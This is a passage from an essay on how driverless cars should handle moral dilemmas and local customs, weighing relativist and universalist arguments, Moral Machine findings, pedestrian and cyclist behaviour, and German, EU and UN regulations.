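Wong starts from an experience he calls moral ambivalence, in which someone recognises that an opposing moral view is reasonable and becomes less sure that their own is the only right one. Gowans, who reviewed Wong's earlier book *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that this experience is common. But it seems a natural response to the case of the boy and the adult, where both sides accept the same two values and differ only over which matters more.

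Reciprocity is a plausible test for which local beliefs a car could follow. A rule that saves white people first fails this test, because people of colour would share the roads on worse terms and get nothing in return. A rule that favours children is easier to defend. Everyone is a child once and most people grow old, so the rule protects people when they are young and disadvantages them when they are older. A rule that favours executives over homeless people looks more like the racial rule, since few homeless people will become executives.

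But Wong's limits are broad, and others could apply them differently. Some very unequal societies have been stable for centuries, and their defenders would say that everyone in them cooperates. Whatever the limits are, they would have to be the same in every country. Philippa Foot, who invented the runaway tram case, reached a similar view from the universalist side. She thought that some moral truths hold for everyone, but other judgements may be true by one society's standards and false by another's.

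Pölzler also suggests that few real societies would want strongly racist or sexist cars, and notes that participants in all three Moral Machine clusters tended to favour women, though this preference would still put men at a disadvantage. Lester (2019), in *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, warns that if billions of machines made the same choice, crossing the street could become much more dangerous for an overweight man than for a fit woman. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, told her that the prejudice in the data suggested that "we shouldn't leave decisions completely in the hands of the demos". Most people choose equal treatment of men and women when a survey allows it, so the Moral Machine may exaggerate how much discrimination people want.

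Minorities can also disagree with the majority. Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in a mostly individualist country such as the United States. If the country's prevailing norms determine what is true for everyone in it, the families are wrong just because they are outnumbered. If they count as a separate group, their beliefs are true for them, but they still share the streets with everyone else. A car that must hit either a member of one of these families or an individualist neighbour can't follow both groups' norms.

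### Governments that misuse local norms

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge on Germany's constitutional court, led the commission that wrote the country's ethical guidelines for driverless cars. He told Lester that he worried about autocratic governments altering the code, and imagined China wanting cars to favour people with higher scores in its social-credit system, which rates citizens on their civic behaviour. Esposito suggested that a Chinese-made car might have access to social-scoring data that American carmakers couldn't get. Both were speculating in 2019 about what could happen.

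A relativist could say that such a car would be wrong even by relativist standards unless most Chinese people believed it was right. If they did, this would be another discriminatory majority, which Wong's limits might rule out. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether most people believed it, because a government could claim that its own policy was a local norm.

Pölzler accepts that relativistic cars would make misuse more likely. The cars' software would have to change whenever moral beliefs changed, so a corrupt change could be mistaken for a routine update. Officials could also manipulate the surveys by rewording questions, choosing who takes part or hiding unwelcome results. Small changes in wording can change the results a lot, as they did for the equal-treatment option in Bigman and Gray's studies. Rich people might bribe officials or manufacturers to make the cars protect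 their families.

A company or government could also tamper with a universal rule. But if every car were supposed to follow the same published rule, testers in any country could look for cars that broke it. However, anyone who corrupted the rule itself would affect cars everywhere, whereas a corrupt local setting would affect only the cars in one place.

### Choosing without knowing which view is true

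Pölzler thinks that moral uncertainty is less of a problem for relativistic cars. A universalist company has to choose between utilitarianism, contractualism and many other theories, which philosophers have debated for centuries without agreeing. A relativist company only has to find out what people believe, which may be difficult but is an empirical question that better surveys could help answer.

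This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the company doesn't know that relativism is true. It has to allow for several possible mistakes at once. Let $r$ be the probability that relativism is true, and $s$ the probability that the survey has correctly identified what most local people believe. Let $q$ be the probability that the survey's answer is right if universalism is true. Ignoring nihilism, the probability that the car does the right thing by following the survey is:

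$$P(\text{right}) = rs + (1-r)q$$

Suppose a survey in one country finds that most people would spare the adult. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that relativism is true. If universalism is true instead, it thinks there is a 40% chance that sparing the adult is right and a 60% chance that sparing the boy is. If it fully trusts the survey, the probability that sparing the adult is right is:

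$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

The company should therefore spare the adult there, even though it thinks universalism is probably true and would otherwise lean towards sparing the boy. In a neighbouring country where most people would spare the boy, the probability that sparing him is right is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. So a company with no firm view on metaethics could build a car that changes its behaviour when it crosses the border.

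But this depends on good surveys. If the company is only 70% confident that the first survey is correct, the probability that sparing the adult is right falls to 0.49, and it no longer has a reason to follow the survey. Even 70% might be too high, because answers to these questions vary so much with the wording.

By the same reasoning, the company should not follow a racist majority. If it is 99% sure that a racist rule is wrong under universalism, the probability that following the majority is right is at most $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.307$. This calculation treats all moral mistakes as equally serious. Endangering an entire minority is much worse than making the wrong choice between two pedestrians in a hard case, so the company should be even more reluctant than the probability alone would justify.

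### The case for local settings without relativism

Many non-relativists want cars to respect local norms because they object to a few companies deciding how cars should treat people all over the world. Shariff told Lester that manufacturers "should be sensitive to the cultural differences" in the places where their cars operate. Otherwise, Lester writes, the algorithms they export might start to look like moral colonialism.

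Pölzler expected manufacturers in the United States, Germany and Japan to make most of these decisions. The Chinese company Pony.ai is now in Croatia, and the American company Waymo is expanding to Tokyo. Chinese companies could therefore impose their values on Europeans as easily as American companies could impose theirs on the Japanese.

Pölzler treats moral colonialism mainly as a practical problem, because people might resent foreign manufacturers or refuse to allow driverless cars that would have saved lives. But those who complain of colonialism usually mean that imposing foreign values is wrong even if nobody resists. Relativism does little to support that objection. In his encyclopedia entry *Moral relativism* (1998), Wong separates the claim that there is no single true morality from the claim that it is wrong to interfere with people who have a different one. The first doesn't imply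 the second. If a manufacturer's own society believed in exporting its values, exporting them would be right by that society's standards.

A better universalist argument is that people who bear a risk have a claim to help set the rules for it. A city's residents can decline to ride in a robotaxi, but they can't avoid walking past one. Engineers in another country don't face that danger, so they shouldn't decide alone how it is shared. This principle applies equally in Croatia, China and the United States, and it gives people in each country a say over the cars on their own streets.

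An earlier principle of Wong's also supports this conclusion. He proposed that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify doing so to them if they were rational and well informed. A company could easily justify reliable brakes to anyone. But if its car put the boy's youth above the adult's lawful crossing, the company would have much more trouble justifying that to a city whose residents had thought carefully and disagreed.

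A universalist company could follow a local rule it believed was mistaken, because local people have the authority to choose the rule. Doctors similarly respect a patient's refusal of a treatment they think the patient should accept.

For a relativist, an accurate survey of residents is enough, even if they never learn what the company did with their answers. But if people have a claim to help set the rules, they have to be able to take part in the decision, so studying them in secret isn't enough. They might also choose the same rule as everyone else. If people in every country freely agreed to minimise expected deaths, programming cars to do so everywhere would not be colonial.

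A universalist can also support different behaviour because circumstances differ, without giving anyone a special say. Crossing on red isn't reckless in the city with broken signals, so a car following a principle about people who knowingly take risks would treat pedestrians there differently. Gowans mentions this as a standard universalist reply to Wong, who answers that circumstances don't explain everything, because some societies just have different priorities.

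### Minorities and visitors

A majority's claim to help set the rules doesn't entitle it to shift danger onto a minority. Suppose that when cars treat everyone equally, each resident of a city has a 5 in a million chance per year of being killed by one. The 90% who belong to the majority then vote for a rule that reduces their own risk to 4.5 in a million but raises the minority's to 9.5. The average risk is:

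$$0.9 \times 4.5 + 0.1 \times 9.5 = 5$$

The total number of deaths stays the same, so the aim of minimising expected deaths gives no reason to reject the new rule. But the minority's risk has almost doubled. Its members have a claim to a say for the same reason as everyone else, and the majority has used its say to override theirs. A universalist who accepts local rules because of what people at risk are owed should therefore reject this one.

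This doesn't give minorities a veto over everything. If a city votes for a lower speed limit, people who wanted to drive faster have lost a fair vote, and the limit applies to them as it does to everyone else.

Visitors face the same dangers as residents but usually have no vote. Tourists already accept local speed limits, which seems reasonable because the limits are public and don't single them out. A local rule about people who cross on red could also be acceptable if visitors could find out about it before they stepped into the road, but a rule that protected residents before foreigners would not be, because it would single visitors out.

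Countries whose cars follow different age rules could each treat their lifelong residents fairly and still treat migrants unfairly. Favouring the young seems fair partly because everyone is young at some point. But someone who grows up in a country where cars favour the old, and retires to one where they favour the young, would be at a disadvantage in both.

Even people who want cars to adapt to local norms tend to set limits. Several experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted cars to adapt, but one argued that they should follow the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them. The experts could think that safety should limit local variation without taking a position on relativism.

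### Which views allow local settings

The table below applies five views to three local beliefs. The first is that a car should spare the adult crossing legally over the boy crossing on red. The second is that it should spare one child over two older people who face the same risk. The third is that it should give an ethnic minority less protection than everyone else.

| View | Spare the adult over the boy | Spare one child over two older people | Protect a minority less |
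|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relativism | Required | Required | Required |
| Wong's relativism with limits | Required | Required if the limits allow it | Forbidden |
| Minimising expected deaths | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted if total deaths don't rise |
| Universalism that forbids using personal characteristics | Permitted if based only on the signal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Universalism that gives people at risk a say | Required if local people choose it | Depends on how much their say counts against an extra death | Forbidden |

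A company that wanted only to minimise expected deaths might still follow local opinion in the second case if doing so persuaded enough people to use safer cars. In the third case, that objective gives too little protection by itself. A developer who used it would need to add a hard constraint against discrimination and justify that constraint on grounds other than the number of deaths.

None of the five views forbids a local setting that spares the adult because of the signal, so a company could adopt one without first deciding whether relativism is true. The case of the child and the two older people is much harder. If everyone on the chosen path would die, following local opinion means one more death each time, and the company has to decide whether local people have the authority to accept that on behalf of the older people who would be killed.

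## Local customs in everyday driving

A driverless car in an unfamiliar city encounters local customs every few minutes, long before it faces a crash dilemma. Some customs are pure conventions, like driving on the left. Others determine who faces more danger, and people can object to those on moral grounds. A company can't tell the two apart just by recording how people drive.

### Yielding to pedestrians

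At a crossing without traffic lights, the law may give pedestrians priority, but drivers don't always yield. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* cites observations at a zebra crossing where vehicles failed to give way in 34% of cases. In another 46%, pedestrians waited until the vehicles had stopped, and in 18% they waited until the vehicles had slowed down. Only 2% of pedestrians walked out without waiting for drivers to react.

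How often drivers yield to pedestrians depends on the place and on who is waiting. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* reviews research suggesting that drivers are less likely to stop for a small group than for a large one, and that some speed up to discourage people from crossing.

Where drivers seldom yield, people in cars save time, while pedestrians wait or take a risk. Who goes first is partly a convention, since a street where pedestrians always waited for a gap could be fairly safe if everyone knew the rule. But a driver who accelerates towards a pedestrian gains priority by threatening to hurt them. A custom of not yielding also doesn't prove that local people approve of it. Some drivers in the research behind the Shanghai study didn't know that pedestrians had the right of way.

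Pedestrians also have no driver to look at when a driverless car approaches. The focus-group study cites research in which 84% of pedestrians said they tried to make eye contact with approaching drivers. A driverless car has to show what it will do through its movement instead, mainly by slowing down early. It may need to slow even earlier in a city where drivers seldom yield, because pedestrians there have less reason to expect it to stop.

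### Crossing on red or away from a crossing

For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé, Bellut and colleagues filmed pedestrians at three sites in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. The sites had similar traffic speeds and numbers of pedestrians. In a sample of 5,445 crossings, pedestrians crossed against a red light 41.9% of the time in Strasbourg, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya.

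Two cities can't represent two countries, but a twentyfold difference is hard to attribute to chance. Pelé and colleagues link it to French individualism and Japanese respect for rules. They also consider whether such habits might emerge from local interactions, in which case neither habit would be better, as with driving on the left or right. That comparison doesn't fit red lights well, because driving on either side is equally safe, whereas Australian research they cite found a collision risk eight times higher when people crossed on red than on green.

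Street design also affects where people cross. According to *Street life and pedestrian activities in smart cities*, people who cross away from marked crossings tend to do so when there is a gap in the traffic. Crossing in this way may indicate that a street has too few marked crossings. Moral beliefs probably also influence how people cross, though the rule of law was only weakly related to how Moral Machine participants judged jaywalkers.

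A car can respond to these differences without a local moral setting. Suppose it approaches a green light while someone waits at the kerb. Slowing down would add 1 second to the trip, and the developer has given hitting a pedestrian a penalty equal to 20,000 seconds of delay. If the chance that the person steps out and the car hits them is 2 in 10,000, keeping its speed has an expected penalty of 4 seconds, so the car slows. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty is 0.2 seconds, and the car keeps its speed. As in this invented example, the same penalties could make a car more cautious in Strasbourg than in Nagoya because only its predictions would differ between the two cities.

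This approach is more dangerous for people who don't behave as the car expects. A visitor from Strasbourg who crosses on red in Nagoya would meet cars that had slowed down less. Pelé and colleagues removed tourists from their data, but a company has to plan for them.

A uniform rule about blame would affect Strasbourg and Nagoya very differently. If a car gave less protection to anyone crossing on red, the rule would apply to 42% of the crossings filmed in Strasbourg and 2% of those in Nagoya. Geisslinger and colleagues take account of whether people obey traffic rules when their planner distributes risk, partly because pedestrians might otherwise take advantage of a car that they know will stop. They partly offset the penalty for pedestrians by assigning motor vehicles some responsibility however well they are driven, since their mass and speed create most of the danger.

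### Passing a cyclist

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel.

The specialists watched a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line prohibited crossing into the opposite lane, which was empty, and the passenger had a meeting to get to. Many predicted that the car would stay behind, because developers program such cars to obey the law. But several thought that it should overtake. They argued that a car close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable, and that the queue behind the car could create new risks. Only one specialist, the only one with a legal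 background, explicitly said that the car should stay behind.

The interviewers asked what would happen, not what should happen, so the specialists who volunteered a moral opinion may not represent the rest. The answers also depended on which country's law each specialist had in mind. One based in the United Kingdom said overtaking would be legal there if the cyclist was travelling below 10 miles per hour.

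Traffic conditions can matter more than the country. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) simulates a similar two-lane road, but with dense traffic in the opposite lane. A planner without ethical constraints tried to squeeze past the cyclist, leaving very little room, while one with them stayed behind. Overtaking is much safer for the cyclist when the opposite lane is empty, because the car can move fully into it.

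Where drivers habitually pass cyclists very closely, the drivers save a few seconds and the cyclists bear nearly all the added danger. The habit may be an ordinary part of local traffic, but it isn't a convention like driving on the left. Cyclists would have a moral complaint about it even if every driver did it.

### How people would divide the space

A car can also shift risk by moving slightly within its own lane. One Google patent describes a car that keeps further from a truck on one side, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. Krügel and Matthias Uhl cite the patent in a paper on an experiment they ran in Germany in 2021, before their eight-country study.

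The study showed each person in a representative sample of 1,807 participants one of 29 traffic situations. In each situation, a driverless car was travelling between two other road users, and participants could move it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position minimised the chance of any collision. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that user more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

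When each neighbouring car had one occupant, participants put the driverless car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more occupants than the other, they moved the driverless car away from the fuller one. Going from equal numbers to five against one shifted the average position by about 9 steps. The shift was slightly, but not significantly, smaller when participants imagined riding in the driverless car themselves, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. Nearly all of the 108 people in a follow-up study understood that leaving the middle increased this risk.

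An invented example shows what is at stake. An empty driverless car travels between a car with four occupants and a car with one. Moving towards the single occupant halves the risk on one side and doubles it on the other:

| Per million passes | Middle | Closer to the single occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the car carrying four | 10 | 5 |
| Collisions with the car carrying one | 10 | 20 |
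| All collisions | 20 | 25 |
| Expected deaths | 4 × 10 + 10 = 50 | 4 × 5 + 20 = 40 |

The middle position gives all five people the same risk and causes the fewest collisions. The other position causes fewer deaths, but the person travelling alone faces four times the risk of each person in the fuller car. A developer therefore has to choose between minimising expected deaths and sharing risk equally.

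Participants leaned towards saving more people, but the experiment can't show how many would accept the full move. An average shift of 9 steps could come from most people moving a little, or from some moving a lot while others chose the middle. A real car would also need a count of the people in nearby vehicles, which Krügel and Uhl suggest connected cars could share.

When there was a cyclist on one side and a car with one occupant on the other, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The cyclist's greater vulnerability couldn't explain it, since every collision was fatal. A possible justification is that cyclists create less danger for others. But participants moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car increased.

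Krügel and Uhl later found similar preferences in eight countries, so a company has little reason to use a different moral weight in each, even if local drivers leave different amounts of room.

### Merging in dense traffic

Where two lanes become one, drivers in some places take turns, while in others whoever moves first takes the gap. Either habit can work if everyone expects it. A driverless car that waits to be let in may wait a long time where drivers don't take turns, and one that pushes in may alarm people where they do.

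The most considerate driving isn't necessarily the safest. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* compares a planner that minimises the car's own risk, one that minimises risk to others and a collective planner that minimises everyone's risk together. At a simulated T-junction, the collective planner kept each risk nearly as low as the planner designed to minimise it did. Across all the scenarios, the planner that minimised risk to others put the car in significant danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

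Merging is the best of the four cases for following local custom. The people affected are mostly drivers, who are about equally well protected and will each gain on some occasions and lose on others. Motorcyclists are an exception. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain…* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a crash in London in June 2026, when a Waymo car leaving a traffic queue to turn right collided with an oncoming motorbike. A mistake in such a manoeuvre is far more dangerous for the rider than for anyone in the car, although one crash doesn't prove that the software handled British traffic badly.

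### Is the customary car the predictable one?

The main safety argument for following custom is that other people can predict what the car will do. Suryana and colleagues report advice to adapt to regional habits, such as who yields to whom, and a warning not to copy unsafe ones. The comments they cite on yielding come from one social scientist and the warning comes from one safety consultant, so neither is a consensus of the study's 18 experts.

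The consultant wanted cars to obey the rules at roundabouts whatever local drivers do, but also thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. These positions are consistent if safety takes priority over both law and custom.

Waymo says that assertive driving helps its cars blend in on San Francisco's streets and makes them more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said this had been necessary to expand in such a busy city.

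Marc Schreiber told the newspaper he was surprised when a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. He had preferred the cars when they followed traffic laws strictly. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) notes that most human drivers make this kind of rolling start, even though it is technically against the rules. The change may have made the cars more predictable for drivers behind them but less predictable for pedestrians who had learned to expect them to wait.

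Even when custom does reduce surprises, the injuries it prevents may be less serious than those it causes. Suppose that human drivers seldom yield at a certain crossing. In a million encounters, a driverless car that stops causes 6 injuries when drivers hit it from behind, and 1 injury to a pedestrian. A car that keeps going causes no injuries from behind but 4 to pedestrians. Following custom causes fewer injuries, 4 instead of 7. But if 1 in 10 of the pedestrians dies and only 1 in 200 of the people hurt from behind does, the expected deaths are:

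$$\text{stopping: } \frac{1}{10} + \frac{6}{200} = 0.13 \qquad \text{keeping going: } \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

These figures are also invented, and a wide road could reverse the result. If a stopped car hides pedestrians from drivers in the next lane, who don't stop, yielding might injure 5 pedestrians per million encounters instead of 1. Expected deaths would then rise to 0.53, and the custom would be safer for pedestrians too. A company therefore needs injury data for particular kinds of street before claiming that following custom is safer.

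### Does copying a custom entrench it?

Critics can also object that a driverless fleet would help to preserve whatever danger it copied. Suppose that 10% of human drivers yield at a crossing, each independently of the others. If driverless cars make up a share $f$ of the traffic and always yield, the chance that the next car yields is:

$$q = f + (1-f) \times 0.10$$

If each car yields with probability $q$, an average of $(1-q)/q$ cars pass before one yields. With no driverless cars, local drivers yield 10% of the time and the average is 9. If driverless cars make up 20% of traffic and always yield, $q$ rises to 0.28 and the average falls to about 2.6. If they instead copy local drivers, the average stays at 9 however large the fleet becomes.

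Human drivers might also start to yield more if they often saw other cars do it. Pelé and colleagues found that pedestrians were strongly influenced by the people around them when deciding whether to cross, but drivers may not respond to robotaxis in the same way. Pedestrians who got used to cars stopping might also step out in front of a human driver who didn't stop.

The objection is strongest when a custom shifts danger onto people who are already vulnerable. Koopman and Widen, a safety engineer and a law professor, argue that a driverless car isn't acceptably safe just because it reduces overall risk. They say its developers must also, among other things, limit how much risk it shifts onto vulnerable people. A car that saved many lives on fast roads could fail this test if it made crossing the street more dangerous.

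This objection doesn't apply to every custom. If driverless cars take turns at a merge because local drivers do, they help preserve a harmless habit. A car can also anticipate a dangerous custom without following it. At a roundabout, for example, it can obey the rules and leave more room for drivers who ignore them.

### How companies prepare for new places

Companies mostly discuss the practical side of adaptation. *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027* (Herger, 2026) mentions left-hand traffic and streets much narrower than American ones as challenges for Waymo in Japan, where the company has been testing with the taxi app GO and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu. In Munich, Waymo's first cars won't drive themselves, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

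A company can record how local people behave on the road by having humans drive its cars before the software takes over. These recordings can train the software to predict what local drivers will do or to imitate them. Prediction is useful everywhere, but where local drivers pass cyclists too closely, imitation could teach the car to do the same, even if no engineer decided that it should.

Preparation also has limits. Even in the United States, Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026). In November 2026, the company temporarily stopped driverless journeys on American motorways after a series of incidents, according to *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026). A car that still has trouble with familiar roads will probably also misread some foreign customs.

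Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* warns that assertive cars could damage Waymo's reputation by seeming impatient, even if they are safer overall, and discusses what this could mean for London. A company could address this concern by reporting injuries and near misses separately for pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars, before and after it makes its cars more assertive in a city. Residents could then see whether the change made traffic safer for everyone or saved passengers time while putting pedestrians at greater risk.

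## What laws fix and what they leave to each country

A company can follow a local custom or moral belief only as far as the law allows. As of December 2026, Germany and the European Union have binding rules about how a driverless car may treat people when it can't avoid endangering someone. Many other places have only general safety rules, or guidance without legal force. Driverless cars must obey local traffic law almost everywhere, but none of the main texts settles whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

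### The German commission's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by Udo Di Fabio, had no power to make law, but legislators based a statute on its rules. Kirchmair (2023) compares the rules with the statute in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

Rule 7, which hardly anyone disputes, puts human life before animals and property when a car can't avoid doing damage. A car should therefore hit a dog or a parked van if the only alternative is to hit a person.

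Rule 9 is more restrictive. It prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't. For example, a car may not swerve onto a pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers.

The commission had far more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should matter. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members couldn't agree on how to reconcile these statements, and their report contains arguments for both.

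The argument against choosing whom to save by counting lives comes from a ruling by Germany's constitutional court about hijacked aircraft. The court reasoned that a state violates the dignity of innocent people when it kills them to save others, because it treats them as mere instruments. The argument for counting lives resembles veil-of-ignorance reasoning. If the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people who later die because of it.

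The commission accepted that this could justify minimising the number of victims, but refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It was more open to comparing the number of victims when several people are already in immediate danger. If a car is about to kill three people and could swerve so that it hits only one or two, minimising harm might be permissible, though the members disagreed about that as well.

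According to Rule 8, nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas or program them in an ethically unquestionable way. The commission added that criminal law doesn't provide the answer. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler discussed such a driver, who can't stop and can only choose whom to hit, and thought the law should certainly not punish him. But as Kirchmair points out, excusing someone who had a fraction of a second to react doesn't establish what engineers should program in advance.

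### What became German law

Section 1e of Germany's road traffic act, as amended in July 2021, requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. The system has to meet these conditions:

- Its design must serve to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each one is and give human life the highest priority.
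- If every option would harm human life, the system must not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

A decree of June 2022 added that when a driverless car can save its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not treat protecting the others as less important than protecting the occupants. A Mercedes representative had earlier announced that the company's driverless cars would put their occupants' safety first, and Kirchmair reports that the provision has become known as the "Mercedes rule".

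Legislators left the commission's ban on offsetting victims out of the act, and they didn't require cars to save the larger group either. A manufacturer could apparently program cars to minimise expected deaths, choose at random or always brake in lane without breaching the act. But most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting lives, so a manufacturer whose cars chose by the number of lives couldn't safely rely on the ban's absence from the act.

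Kirchmair objects that this gap leaves life-and-death decisions to private companies. Software needs much more precise instructions than a human driver, and many programs could satisfy a general duty to reduce harm. Kirchmair argues that if legislators want to control the result, "we have to put numbers in the law".

### Whether other European countries could count lives

Germany's constitution guarantees human dignity in its first article. Austria and several other European countries have no such explicit guarantee, and Kirchmair doubts that the German prohibition applies there. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger argues that it does, and that an algorithm may not choose the option that kills the fewest people. Other Austrian scholars disagree.

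Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, also binds nearly all European states. Kirchmair argues that it neither forbids nor requires a car to save the larger group. A state that banned counting lives would let people die whom cars could have saved, while one that required it would be responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. The European Court of Human Rights hasn't ruled on the question, and it often leaves countries some room to decide such matters. European countries could therefore end up with different rules on counting lives.

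Kirchmair leans towards counting. In the article's main example, a car is heading for five people and could swerve and kill one. If the car chose at random, the average number of deaths would be:

$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 3$$

In a crash where swerving kills one person and staying on course kills five, staying on course is worse only because the larger group is straight ahead. If the larger group were straight ahead in half of such crashes, a car that never swerved would kill three people on average, still two more than a car that always spared the larger group.

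Kirchmair considers the comparison with hijacked aircraft misleading. Shooting down a plane deliberately kills everyone on board, whereas a car's software usually compares one chance of avoiding harm with another. Road users also face similar risks, so they could agree in advance to a rule that lowers those risks. But the rule might not lower the risk for people who are usually in the smaller group, such as lone motorcyclists.

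A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights gives the argument limited support. Russian forces used gas against terrorists in a Moscow theatre, although it also endangered the hostages. The court found that this use of potentially lethal force did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. But, as Kirchmair concedes, the forces were trying to save those same hostages. Hitting a pedestrian to save five other people does not benefit the pedestrian.

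### The European Union's rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding in every EU member state. It governs type approval, which a manufacturer needs from an authority before it can sell a type of vehicle. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, as well as automated parking. It therefore applies to a robotaxi with a fixed service area, but not to a private car that can drive itself anywhere.

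Its technical requirements set two rules for emergencies in which every option puts someone's life at risk. Under point 2.1.1.1, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Point 2.1.1.2 forbids the system to prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting people outside.

The passenger rule forbids a car from giving passengers more weight than pedestrians, but it allows the reverse. A car that gave each pedestrian a weight of 3 and each passenger a weight of 1 would comply, as would one that gave everyone a weight of 1.

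No provision mentions the number of people at risk. Point 2.1.1 requires the car to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. Kirchmair notes that this could include steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one, depending on how authorities interpret it. Authorities could also read the requirement as a duty to brake and steer well, with no instruction about whom to hit.

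The regulation also requires a car to give the highest priority to protecting human life. This is best read as putting life before property and convenience when they conflict, because taken literally it would rule out driving altogether.

For ordinary driving, the regulation comes closer to a maximising objective. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level, for occupants and other road users, is higher than with a human driver in a comparable service. Suppose human-driven taxis in a town injure 8 passengers and 2 cyclists per million trips, and robotaxis would injure 2 passengers and 4 cyclists. Total injuries would fall from 10 to 6, but injuries to cyclists would double. If "overall" means the total, the robotaxis would pass this test, although Koopman and Widen would object to shifting risk onto cyclists. Under another provision, a car's strategy for avoiding crashes should take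 account of how vulnerable people are, but the provision doesn't specify how much weight to give this.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the provisions on dilemmas. It mainly added detailed requirements for automated valet parking and prepared for unlimited sales of cars with this feature. Other fully automated vehicles approved under the EU's small-series scheme remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with anyone who is on its path or crosses it. This strict requirement is realistic in a car park because the car can go slowly enough to stop.

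Point 1.3 requires a car to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating. The regulation also preserves each member state's right to regulate how these vehicles circulate and operate in traffic. A car that crosses a border may therefore have to follow different speed limits or overtaking rules, but it can't start favouring children in an emergency. France belongs to the Moral Machine's Southern cluster, where the preference for the young was strongest. Even if most French people wanted robotaxis to act on that preference, the manufacturer couldn't get approval for it.

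In its comments on a draft of the regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted authorities to test-drive the car in the other countries its approval covers and check that it recognises the border and adapts to the change of rules. It argued that auditing the manufacturer's documents would not be enough.

### The United Nations regulations of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among their supporters.

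The forum adopted two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members can recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The UN Regulation is still not in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

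The global version becomes binding only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules. China seems more willing. A Chinese representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to UN meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

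Both versions require a manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. A robotaxi's safety case would start with the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, such as certain districts, speeds and weather. The manufacturer would then identify what could go wrong in those conditions, explain how the car deals with each hazard, and support its claims with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. It also needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and audits it uses to control safety from development until the cars leave service. Once the cars are on the road, it has to monitor them and report safety problems.

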